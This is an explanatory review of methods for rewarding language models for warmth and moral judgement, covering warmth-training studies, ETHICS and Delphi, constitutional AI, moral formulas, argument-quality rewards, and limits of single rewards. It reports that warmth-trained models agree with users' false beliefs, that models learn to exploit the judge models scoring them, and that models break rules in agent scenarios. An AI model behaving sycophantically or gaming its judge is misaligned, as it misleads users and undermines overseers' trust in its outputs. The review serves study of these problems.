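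In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to write warmer versions of ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 conversations with people. The instructions, given in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to preserve all factual details while validating the user's feelings and sounding like a trusted friend. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the new replies. They did not use a reward model, but the results matter for anyone who plans to reward warmth.

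The original models answered 4% to 35% of questions incorrectly, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points, but it was 11.9 when the user expressed sadness and about 11 when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's illustration, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is higher than these averages and seems to describe the worse cases.

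The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except that the smallest model scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. Wang and colleagues' results are therefore less reassuring, because their tests of mathematics, coding and instruction-following would not show whether their chatbot had become more willing to agree with someone who was sad and mistaken.

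Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Changes in error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise, which suggests that the warmth caused the damage.

Shi and colleagues dispute this. They used a larger set of the same kind of conversations and also trained on the original replies without changing their tone, a comparison the earlier study lacked. Training on the original replies lowered Llama 8B's score by 9 points on a test of common misconceptions, the same drop as with warmth training, and by 16 points on a test of honesty under pressure, twice the drop with warmth training. They concluded that much of the damage came from training on chatty conversations that were unlike the test questions.

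Their next experiment makes the harm from warmth training harder to explain away. They trained three small models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks. Warmth training now barely affected the models' scores on common misconceptions, but honesty fell for all three, by 23, 9 and 13 points. When the researchers instead matched the tone to the task, for example by using firm replies to discourage sycophancy, honesty changed by −8, +20 and −6 points. The honesty test has only 125 questions, so a difference of a few points means little, but the warm version was less honest than the matched version for all three models.

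Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues trained models with about 8 billion parameters, while the cold-style comparison used larger ones. Small models may get worse after almost any additional training, and larger ones only when that training rewards agreement or reassurance.

The studies also leave some doubt about what "warmth" means. Ibrahim and colleagues measured it with an automatic score for language typical of close relationships. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the reply that people found more empathetic got the higher score only 31% of the time. Human raters confirmed that the trained models seemed warmer, but a friendly manner is not the same as empathy. It may be possible to train a model to understand people's feelings without making it reluctant to contradict them.

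### When the most comforting answer is not the best

Suppose a woman promised to drive her mother to a hospital appointment but stayed out late and overslept. Her mother missed the appointment and has to wait three months for another. The woman feels guilty and tells a chatbot that it wasn't really her fault, because her mother could have taken a taxi. The mood scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100.

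| Reply | Her mood that night | Her mood a month later |
|---|---|---|
| "You're right, it wasn't your fault. She could have taken a taxi." | 70 | 40 |
| "You broke a promise that mattered, so it makes sense that you feel bad. You could apologise tonight and ask the clinic about cancellations." | 45 | 65 |
| "You let your mother down." | 15 | 35 |

If the reward is her mood that night divided by 100, the excuse gets a reward of 0.70 and the honest, kind reply gets 0.45. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the excuse over the kind reply by $e^{0.25/0.1}$, or about 12.

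Wang and colleagues' simulator could give either reply the higher emotion score, depending on the woman's hidden aim. In 66 of their 500 training scenarios, the user wants to hear that they are not at fault, and in another 66 the user wants help with self-reflection. The scoring questions do not cover whether the woman was to blame.

Her mood a month later ranks the replies correctly here, but only because the example assumes that the excuse stops comforting her. If it kept comforting her, a reward model could detect the problem only by checking whether the reply matched what had happened. The model would also need to detect undeserved guilt. If the hospital had sent the wrong date, telling her that it wasn't her fault would be both comforting and correct.

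Telling a model to be more accurate doesn't solve this. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With ordinary instructions, they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Telling them to prioritise accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but seven then failed more often to give users the validation their situation warranted. About half of these new failures were severe. A reward model that penalised only sycophancy could also make a chatbot colder, so developers need to measure coldness as well. They also need to score whole conversations, because 94% of the failures found in the tests came after the first reply.

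Grief is also difficult because the person may not want to feel better. A widower who wants to talk about his wife might cry after a good reply and feel more cheerful after a change of subject. His emotional preference, meaning his preference about how he feels or how others treat him emotionally, is to be allowed to grieve. Wang and colleagues' simulator can represent some preferences like this, because one of its hidden aims is to receive deep empathy rather than simple comfort. But a real user's aim isn't written down, so the reward model would have to infer it from what he says, and he may not be sure of it himself.

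## How can judgements of right and wrong be turned into a training signal?

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to persuade his sister to sell him her half of their late father's house for far less than it is worth. He may never give effective advice a low rating, so a reward model could learn to penalise that advice only from other evidence that cheating his sister is wrong.

Researchers have tried four ways of supplying that evidence. They have collected people's verdicts on particular acts, written principles for a language model to apply, turned moral theories into formulas, and rewarded moral arguments for being well made.

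### Collecting people's verdicts

The most direct method is to ask people whether acts are wrong and train a model to predict their answers. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues did this in 2021 with ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. For the part on everyday morality, paid online workers wrote short first-person accounts of acceptable and clearly wrong behaviour. Other workers labelled the accounts, and the researchers dropped those the labellers disagreed on. Longer accounts came from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues later used to study sycophancy, and the researchers kept only those on which at least 95% of voters agreed.

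The part on duty includes excuses for models to judge. For example, someone might ask a woman, "Weren't you supposed to drive your mother to the hospital?" A labeller would accept "No, my brother is taking her" and reject "No, I drove her last year". A model got credit only if it judged every excuse in a small group correctly, which made it harder to succeed by guessing. Across all five parts, the best model in the original study scored 71% on average, compared with 24% for guessing. It scored only 48% on a harder set, from which the researchers had removed items that models could solve from superficial cues.

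In a project called Jiminy Cricket, Hendrycks and colleagues also used these verdicts to steer agents playing text adventures. The agents typed commands, some of which meant stealing or hurting people. When a classifier trained on ETHICS rated a command as probably wrong, the program subtracted a fixed amount from the command's estimated value, so the agent became less likely to choose it. These agents behaved immorally less often than agents without this penalty and got about as far in the games.

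Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2021, learned from about 1.7 million judgements, including those in ETHICS. People who checked its answers to test questions agreed with about 92% of them. It could handle some exceptions, judging it wrong to kill a bear, acceptable to kill a bear to save one's child, and wrong to kill a bear to please one's child. But when members of the public typed in their own questions, they soon found that Delphi approved of genocide "if it makes everybody happy". It also rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman.

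Delphi could score 92% and still fail in these ways because the test questions resembled its training data. It had probably learned that phrases about happiness tend to accompany approval, and nobody had labelled a question that paired happiness with genocide. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) similarly argue in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that most tests in this field let models exploit surface cues in short descriptions.

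### Is predicting verdicts the same as moral competence?

Critics such as Zeerak Talat and colleagues object that a fixed label leaves out the deliberation and disagreement involved in moral judgement. Delphi's creators replied that they were describing people's judgements and did not intend the system to be an authority on ethics. This is a fair defence of the research. A spam filter is useful without understanding fraud, and a model that predicts moral verdicts could likewise catch obvious wrongs. But a reward model also has to score the unusual answers that training produces, and the predictor is least reliable on those.

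*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) draws on Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance, giving acceptable answers, and moral competence, giving them for morally appropriate reasons. A model might imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitment behind it. However, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found that models' internal activity separates concepts such as care and fairness much as people do, so the reasoning need not be mere imitation.

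Libert and colleagues tested for competence without deciding which verdicts were right. They put nine language models in three simulated jobs, each ending in a choice between two defensible actions. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for legal review, but an engineer asks it to intervene at once. The researchers wrote each scenario at five levels of seriousness. In this one, the levels range from a contained leak to one that threatens a wildlife reserve and a school. They also wrote five versions of each level that differed only in wording, and ran every combination 100 times.

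A coherent model should make the same choice however someone words the scenario. Its choices can change as the stakes rise, but only in one direction, and they shouldn't look random. When everyone involved prefers one option and the relevant authority allows it, the model should choose that option. The overall score is the geometric mean of four measures, one for each requirement, so a model that completely fails any one of them scores 0.

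No model met all four requirements in all three jobs. Rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an action by 99 percentage points, the largest change for any model. For eight of the nine models, the change exceeded 50 points in at least one scenario. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6, and doing well in one job did not predict doing well in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 as an assistant for a financial company.

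The randomness setting also affects how often a model breaks the rules. In a separate insider-trading scenario, DeepSeek V3.1 broke them in 5.3% of runs with no added randomness and in 53.3% at a moderate setting.

Three scripted scenarios are a small sample, and some of the requirements are debatable. A model that splits evenly between two defensible options may reflect a real dilemma, but one that nearly always intervenes under one wording and almost never under another is harder to defend. These results suggest that high scores on sets of moral questions, which usually give each question in a single wording, are weak evidence of how a model will act. They are also a reason for caution when using a language model to produce moral labels, although Libert and colleagues tested models as agents rather than as judges of other models' answers.

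### Applying written principles

A written principle can cover cases that nobody has labelled, if someone or something can apply it. Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude in January 2026. In it, Anthropic prohibits a few things absolutely, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, but mostly explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to a rulebook, with ranked levels of authority and many worked examples. OpenAI wants its models to avoid flattering users. It also wants them to present several perspectives on contested moral questions, but to state plainly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong.

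One of Anthropic's examples is about honesty with a grieving person whose pet has died of a preventable illness that nobody caught in time. The person asks whether they could have done anything differently. Anthropic does not want Claude to claim that nothing could have been done. Claude can point out that hindsight makes clear what was not clear at the time, and that the person's grief reflects how much they cared.

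Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to write training data and rank possible responses. It has not published every detail of the scoring, but Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described the basic method, "constitutional AI", in 2022. A language model receives a principle and two answers, and the probability it assigns to each answer being better becomes a preference label.

Suppose answer A is "There was nothing you could have done" and answer B is "An earlier check-up might have caught it, but the signs were easy to miss at the time." The judge gives B a probability $p$ of following the principle better. The reward model then minimises a version of the usual logistic loss that allows for uncertain labels:

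$$L = -p\,\ln\sigma(r_B - r_A) - (1-p)\,\ln\sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the gap in scores is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If $p$ is 0.9, the gap is 2.2. Bai and colleagues found that a judge that reasoned step by step was usually much too confident, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. With $p$ reduced to 0.6, the gap is 0.41. Even then, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of B over A by about 58. Without the limit, it would multiply them by about 3.5 billion.

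A moral rubric turns the same principle into a checklist. It might give three points for not denying that the illness was preventable, one for mentioning hindsight and one for acknowledging the grief. Answer A would get 0 out of 5, and Answer B would get 4 because it doesn't acknowledge the person's grief. Giving three points for honesty reflects a moral judgement by the rubric's writer that honesty matters more than comfort here.

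OpenAI has described a related method, deliberative alignment, for its safety rules. A judge model scores the answer using the relevant rules, which the model in training has to recall without being shown them. OpenAI reported that this made its o1 models better at resisting attempts to get around the rules and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

In Bai and colleagues' tests, people rated models trained with constitutional AI as less harmful than models trained on human labels of harmfulness, at a similar level of helpfulness. But when the researchers trained the models for too long, they became preachy or added stock phrases to most answers to hostile prompts, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The principles did not require this, but the judge rated such answers highly, so the policy learned to produce them.

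The main objection to written principles is therefore that the judge still makes most of the moral decisions. A principle about honest kindness doesn't determine whether it is honest to say "the signs were easy to miss" when the dog had been limping for a month. The usual reply is that people can at least read, debate and change the principles, which they cannot do with a million separate labels. That is a real advantage, but it applies much less to the judge's interpretation of the principles.

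Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to prevent a model from exploiting the language model that judges its answers. They pair open-ended moral dilemmas, which the judge scores, with questions whose answers a program can check, and use the results on the checkable questions as a reference. If the model averages 0.80 on these but 0.95 on the open-ended versions, the method treats the excess as a sign that the model is exploiting the judge and makes those open-ended answers less likely. If it averages only 0.60 on the open-ended versions, the method reinforces the answers that the judge scored highly.

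Wang and colleagues report that, across safety, moral reasoning and mathematics, accuracy improved by 12.71% on related groups of prompts and consistency improved by 33.49% on unfamiliar ones. The method seems better suited to mathematics than to morality. Two versions of a sum have the same answer, but a model could reasonably do worse on a real dilemma than on a question about whether to steal from a friend. If training brought the two averages together in that case, the model would learn whatever the judge rewards.

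### Writing a moral theory as a formula

A formula can compute the reward without labellers or a judge. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small language model with moral rewards in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

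There is some need for training on judgements of right and wrong. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that language models playing repeated games often failed to behave morally even when the moral context was explicit, particularly when moral behaviour would have lost them points.

Tennant and colleagues wrote one reward for each of two moral theories. Utilitarians judge acts by their total effect on everyone, so the utilitarian reward adds the two players' points:

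$$R_{\text{util}} = r_{\text{agent}} + r_{\text{other}}$$

Deontologists judge acts by whether they comply with duties. The duty here is not to defect against someone who cooperated in the previous round:

$$R_{\text{deon}} = \begin{cases} -\xi & \text{if the agent defects and the other player cooperated last round} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table uses a common set of payoffs for the game and a penalty $\xi$ of 3.

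| This round | Points (agent, other) | Utilitarian reward | Deontological reward if the other player cooperated last round | Deontological reward if the other player defected last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the agent defects | 4, 0 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Only the other player defects | 0, 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |

The theories differ on how to treat a player who always defects. A utilitarian agent should keep cooperating, because the two players then earn a total of 4 points per round instead of 2, even though the other player gets all 4. The deontological reward is 0 whatever the agent does, because the duty doesn't cover players who have just defected. Neither formula accounts for the possibility that the agent might be entitled to protect itself.

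Moral rewards also led a model to abandon a selfish strategy it had already learned. Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models on four other games. Constant cooperation is the wrong policy in one of these games, so it helps to distinguish a model that has learned to maximise the total payoff from one that has only learned to cooperate. They report that some strategies carried over to several of the games.

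In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) doubt that this shows much generalisation, because the training was long and the new games were similar to the old one. They wanted to train on dilemmas in ordinary language, where there are no points to add up. They took 680 dilemmas on which people disagree and had Claude Sonnet 4 reason about each as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist (who asks what the act would show about one's character), choosing between two actions each time. They then rewarded Qwen-3-4B, a small open model, for making the same choice as Claude had under one of the theories and for reasoning in that theory's style.

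On new dilemmas, the model's alignment score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.757 with utilitarian training and by 0.450 with deontological training. These gains are probably less impressive than they look, because a model that always chose the first of the two listed actions would match the deontological choice in 74.7% of the evaluation cases.

The alignment score can also magnify small differences. It passes the model's rate of agreement with each theory through an exponential formula that makes the three scores add up to 1. If a model agrees equally with all three theories, each scores 0.33. If it agrees with one theory 90% of the time and with the others 70% of the time, and the formula's temperature is 0.1, the first theory scores 0.79.

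An and Du also replace the formula with a language model's assessment of what each theory requires. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues describe earlier work of this kind as relying on keyword heuristics and simple rules, which a model could satisfy by using a theory's vocabulary.

The most serious objection to formulas is that their inputs can be hard to establish. In the prisoner's dilemma, the program has a record of who cooperated and what everyone gained. With the man and his sister, someone would first have to establish whether he was deceiving her and how much the house meant to each of them. If he pays £120,000 for a half worth £200,000, he gains £80,000 and she loses £80,000, so a utilitarian reward that counted only money would not penalise the fraud.

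The rewards Tennant and colleagues use are easy to compute, and anyone can read the formula and see what it encourages. An agent also can't raise its reward through flattery. These advantages may be enough for automated trading or bargaining, where software already records every party's gains, but not for most of the questions people bring to a chatbot.

### Rewarding good arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from the idea that someone who argues well about a dilemma is more likely to judge it well. If so, a reward could be based on the quality of the argument, without anyone having to know the right verdict.

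They needed real dilemmas, because a model can evade a false one by proposing a compromise. A language model extracted 185 candidates from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. It also translated each into logic, as a premise $P$ describing the situation and two duties, $D_1$ and $D_2$. A program called a solver then checked three things:

$$P \wedge D_1 \text{ is possible}, \qquad P \wedge D_2 \text{ is possible}, \qquad P \wedge D_1 \wedge D_2 \text{ is impossible}$$

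In words, the character can fulfil either duty but not both. Of the 185 candidates, 156 passed.

The researchers gave the language model an example to imitate, in which a man steals bread for his sister's starving child. He has a duty to steal the bread if the child is starving, and a duty not to steal it. Because the child is starving, these duties conflict, as they should. But the premise also states that he stole the bread, which makes the second duty impossible to fulfil, so the example would fail the researchers' own test. Removing that statement would fix it. The solver caught several mistakes of this type in a separate set of artificial dilemmas, so the check is useful, but it tests only the translation into logic, not the story itself.

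The researchers then trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4. For each dilemma, they assigned it an ethical theory, such as Kantian or care ethics, and had it write eight arguments. The same model compared every pair of arguments twice, with the order reversed the second time, for a total of 56 comparisons. They gave it a rubric of 15 questions, such as whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the argument answers likely objections. It gave separate verdicts on logic, rhetoric and dialectic, plus an overall verdict, and only the overall verdict counted towards the reward. If reversing the order changed the verdict, the pair counted as a tie.

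Because the Bradley–Terry formula has no ties, the researchers used an extension of it:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the strengths of the two arguments and $\nu$ is greater than 1. If $\nu$ is 1.5 and the arguments are equally strong, each wins 40% of the time and they tie the other 20%. The reward was an argument's estimated strength minus a penalty for being longer than the others in its group.

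The judge was reasonably good at recognising arguments that people like. It compared 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, seeing each pair in both orders, and gave inconsistent answers for about a third of them. On the rest, it chose the argument people preferred 78.5% of the time. Accuracy was 93.3% where people had a strong preference and 55.0% where they were nearly evenly divided.

Training made the model sound much more certain. It used words like "must" and "should" far more often, used "because" less often, and wrote shorter sentences. Whichever theory it was assigned, its answers weighed considerations less and stated obligations more. The effects on separate tests were mixed.

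| Test result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places, on ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect answers to requests for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The third row measures how often the model agreed with both narrators when shown each side of the same quarrel. A model that does this has not judged the quarrel, and it happened almost as often after training as before. The model had become more decisive but no better at judging. A larger judge model also flagged more answers for accepting the user's framing after training than before, but it flagged more than half of the answers both times, so only the direction of the change is reliable.

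De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to reach one, and that the user's own premise is the easiest to use. The design of the tournament probably contributed, because all eight arguments started from the same account of the dilemma and the judge had little chance to reward one for questioning it. If the man says that his sister has never cared about the house, a well-organised argument can lead from that claim to the conclusion that he may buy it cheaply.

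A better judge might fix this, since the model was small and graded its own work. The researchers can't rule that out, because they tried only one size of model, trained each version once and did not ask people to rate its arguments. But the problem persisted when they used artificial dilemmas and when they also trained the model's private reasoning. Showing the untrained model four carefully chosen examples made it more consistent than training did and lowered its rate of siding with the narrator to 26.8%, but it then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases. The method is based on the idea that better arguments lead to better judgements, which seems doubtful if nothing in the reward checks whether an argument's premises are true.

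### When a rule should be broken

Each method treats something different as the truth about right and wrong.

| Source of the reward | What it treats as the truth | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collected verdicts | What most labellers said about similar cases | Approves of a terrible act with a pleasant-sounding condition |
| Written principles | The text, as a language model interprets it | Favours phrases the judge likes |
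| Moral formulas | The payoffs and duties the designer included | Ignores whatever the designer left out |
| Quality of argument | A judge's opinion of which argument is better | Produces confident verdicts from false premises |

People disagree about many moral questions, so every entry in the middle column is contestable. The methods also differ on cases where nearly everyone agrees. Suppose a woman has promised to drive her mother to a routine check-up. As she is leaving, her neighbour shows signs of a heart attack, and the ambulance will take an hour. She should break the promise.

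A model trained on verdicts will probably get this right, because labellers accept such excuses and Delphi could learn similar exceptions. But the flexibility that let Delphi excuse killing a bear to save a child also let it excuse genocide.

A deontological formula would penalise the woman unless its designer had thought of emergencies. A utilitarian one would allow her to help the neighbour, but it would also let her break the promise for any slightly larger benefit, such as a concert she would enjoy a little more than her mother would mind missing the appointment.

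The solver in the argument study could confirm that she can't both keep the promise and drive the neighbour to hospital, but not that saving a life matters more, because it treats both duties as absolute. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest giving duties weights so that the solver could find the least bad option. Someone would then have to choose the weights and decide whether some prohibitions should never be outweighed.

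Written principles handle the case most naturally, because a judge can read a rule in light of its purpose. Anthropic prefers judgement to strict rules partly for this reason. It fears that if it trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that did the person no good, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. But judgement may vary with irrelevant details, as it did in Libert and colleagues' tests.

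Those tests also show that stability is not enough. In the financial scenario, a customer asks about data policies, and the model can either give details or link to the published policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently gave details in the ambiguous version, which was defensible. But it sometimes still gave them after the legal team had found errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Its results imply that when everyone wanted the same option, it chose that option only about 72% of the time. GPT-5.4 always chose the agreed option in that scenario, although its choices in the ambiguous version were unstable.

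Despite its stubbornness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall score of the nine models in that scenario, 0.81. Libert and colleagues warn against using their score as a reward, because the easiest way to raise it may be to follow rigid rules. Rewarding a model for knowing when to break a rule would require matched cases, such as a promise broken because of a heart attack and the same promise broken to go to a concert. People would still have to judge which excuse is good enough, as labellers did for the ETHICS dataset.

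## Can one score represent both what benefits someone and what is wrong?

A designer who gives promise-breaking a weight, so that saving a neighbour's life can outweigh it, assumes that benefits and wrongs can be measured on one scale. Reinforcement learning is based on a more general assumption of this kind, the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed that any goal can be treated as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time.

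### What the reward hypothesis requires

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles in which chance decides which history occurs. They prove that a reward can represent those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | What could break it |
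|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Having no view on how justice compares with mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better | A limit on average harm |
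| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | An absolute prohibition |
| Temporal indifference | An earlier event can shrink the difference between two continuations but not reverse it | "Do the opposite of what you did last time" |

The first four conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and Lambert doubts that human preferences meet them. These four are sufficient if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth is necessary for a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

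*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of a task that no Markov reward can express. An agent has the same two actions in each of two states, and it must choose a different action in each. It doesn't matter which action goes with which state.

A duty to treat people alike has a similar structure. Suppose a chatbot marks two essays that have the same fault, and deducting a mark from both or from neither would be fair. Let the rewards for deducting a mark from the first and second essays be $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the rewards for not deducting be $y_1$ and $y_2$. The fair outcomes score $x_1+x_2$ and $y_1+y_2$, and the unfair ones score $x_1+y_2$ and $y_1+x_2$. The two fair scores add up to the same total as the two unfair scores, so the fair outcomes can't both score higher than both unfair ones.

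A scorer that reads both decisions together avoids the problem, because it can reward decisions that match. Most reward models for chatbots read the whole conversation, so the problem matters less for them than for a robot that receives a reward at every step. But fairness often depends on what the chatbot told other people, which these models don't usually see.

Another difficulty is that rewards depend on what happens, but some instructions are about what could happen, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". Skalse and Abate (2024) identify this problem in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* and call such instructions modal tasks. Respect for a person's freedom often takes this form. Two men may both stay with their partners, but only one has the savings and friends that would let him leave. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express a modal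 task in any one known environment, but that no single reward does so in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. So a designer would have to work out in advance which situations leave the man free to go.

### When eleven people outweigh a betrayal

Suppose a housing charity asks a chatbot to write a fundraising appeal. The appeal would raise more money if it revealed what a client had told the charity in confidence, and she has not agreed to this. The designer gives 1 point for each extra person housed and subtracts 10 for the betrayal, so the revealing appeal scores

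$$R = n - 10$$

where $n$ is the number of extra people housed. An appeal that keeps her secret scores 0. If the betrayal would house nine more people, it scores −1, and if it would house eleven, it scores +1. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a starting model that writes the two appeals equally often, the optimal policy betrays her about once in 22,000 times when nine people would benefit. When eleven would benefit, it keeps her secret about once in 22,000 times.

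Raising the penalty to 1,000 only moves the threshold to 1,001 people. A moral constraint rules out the act however many people it would help. Many people would reject such a strict rule because they think saving enough lives would justify a betrayal. For them, a single score has the right form, and the difficulty is choosing the penalty.

Skalse and Abate show that this trade-off is unavoidable when one reward combines several. If a single reward ranks policies in the same order as some rule for combining $k$ separate rewards, then a fixed weighting of those rewards also produces that order:

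$$R = w_1R_1 + w_2R_2 + \dots + w_kR_k$$

Except in degenerate cases, no fixed weighting of rewards can reproduce a rule that gives one reward strict priority, requires one reward to meet a minimum, or ranks policies by their worst score.

This result concerns the ranking of all policies. If the designer cares only about the best policy, some reward can make almost any chosen policy the best. But choosing that reward requires already knowing the right behaviour, and training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect ones matters. A large penalty can still be a reasonable fix when benefits have a known ceiling. If an appeal could never house more than 500 people, a penalty of 501 would rank every appeal certain to betray the secret below every appeal that keeps it.

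A reward model fitted to preference labels may not learn such a penalty, because no label can mark a response as never acceptable. If 99 in 100 labellers prefer the appeal that keeps the secret, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is 4.6, the same as if 99 in 100 preferred a text with a spelling mistake corrected.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

Constrained optimisation maximises one quantity while keeping another within a limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applies it to language models. Labellers ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they didn't have to weigh one against the other. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness, and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

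The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Labellers also mark each answer as safe or unsafe, and the training loss uses those marks to place zero at the boundary:

$$L_C = -\ln\sigma(C_w-C_l)-\ln\sigma(s_wC_w)-\ln\sigma(s_lC_l)$$

Here $w$ is the more harmful answer of the pair, $l$ is the less harmful one, and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual logistic loss. The other two push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. The cost model can therefore mark both answers in a pair as unsafe, which an ordinary reward model cannot do because its scale has no natural zero.

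Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. They then solved

$$\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge0}\left[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda J_C(\theta)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, $J_R$ is its average reward and $J_C$ is its average cost plus a safety margin. The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as the price of harm. It rises while $J_C$ is above zero and falls while it is below.

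In the charity's case, suppose the designer allows one betrayal per 100 appeals, and each betrayal would house 11 more people. While the penalty per betrayal is below 11, training favours more betrayals, and while it is above 11, training favours fewer. The penalty settles at 11, with betrayals at the 1% limit. If each betrayal would house 50 people, the penalty would rise to 50. This works better than a fixed penalty, because a larger benefit doesn't lead to more betrayals. But the best policy still commits as many betrayals as the limit allows.

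A limit on the average harm score can also allow serious harm. If 99 answers score −0.1 and one scores 9, the average is −0.009, which meets a limit of zero. By contrast, *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts an answer as safe only if its own score is zero or less.

Human evaluations showed that three rounds of Safe RLHF made a small model, Alpaca-7B, both more helpful and less harmful. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will stay within its limit on average cost. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), later methods replace this limit with a guarantee that holds with high probability, or with a condition on the whole distribution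 of costs. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF also takes a lot of memory and computing power, because developers have to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself.

### Putting one consideration first

A lexicographic ordering ranks options by the most important consideration and uses the next one only to break ties. If avoiding betrayal comes first, no number of people housed can outweigh a betrayal.

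Exact ties almost never happen when a model estimates the scores. Suppose a scorer gives one appeal a 98.1% chance of wronging nobody and another a 98.0% chance. The strict ordering picks the first, even if the second would house 100 more people and the 0.1-point difference is only noise.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps every policy whose first score is within some slack, $\varepsilon$, of the best, then chooses among them by the second score. With a slack of one percentage point, the charity's chatbot could choose the second appeal. But it would choose a third appeal, with a 97.2% chance of wronging nobody, if that housed just one more person than the second. Setting the slack is a moral decision because it determines how much extra risk of wrongdoing even the smallest gain can justify.

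Lexicographic goals are also hard to train on. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use the Bellman equation, which calculates an action's long-term value from its immediate reward and the value of what follows. Tercan and Prabhu explain in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that this equation doesn't apply to lexicographic tasks. The few earlier methods therefore lacked theoretical guarantees, and some failed to reach the goal. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes and test them on benchmark problems.

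### Absolute rules under risk

In the example so far, the betrayal is certain. In practice, the charity might disguise the client's details, but a neighbour might still recognise her.

If exposing someone carries a penalty of 10, an appeal that houses one person but has a 10% risk of exposing her scores $1-0.1\times10=0$, the same as writing nothing. The appeal would therefore be allowed at any lower risk, which may seem far too lenient. An absolute rule violates continuity because it has no such break-even point, so even a one-in-a-million risk is unacceptable, whatever the benefit. If every option carries some risk, including writing nothing, the rule requires the least risky one, regardless of how many people it would help.

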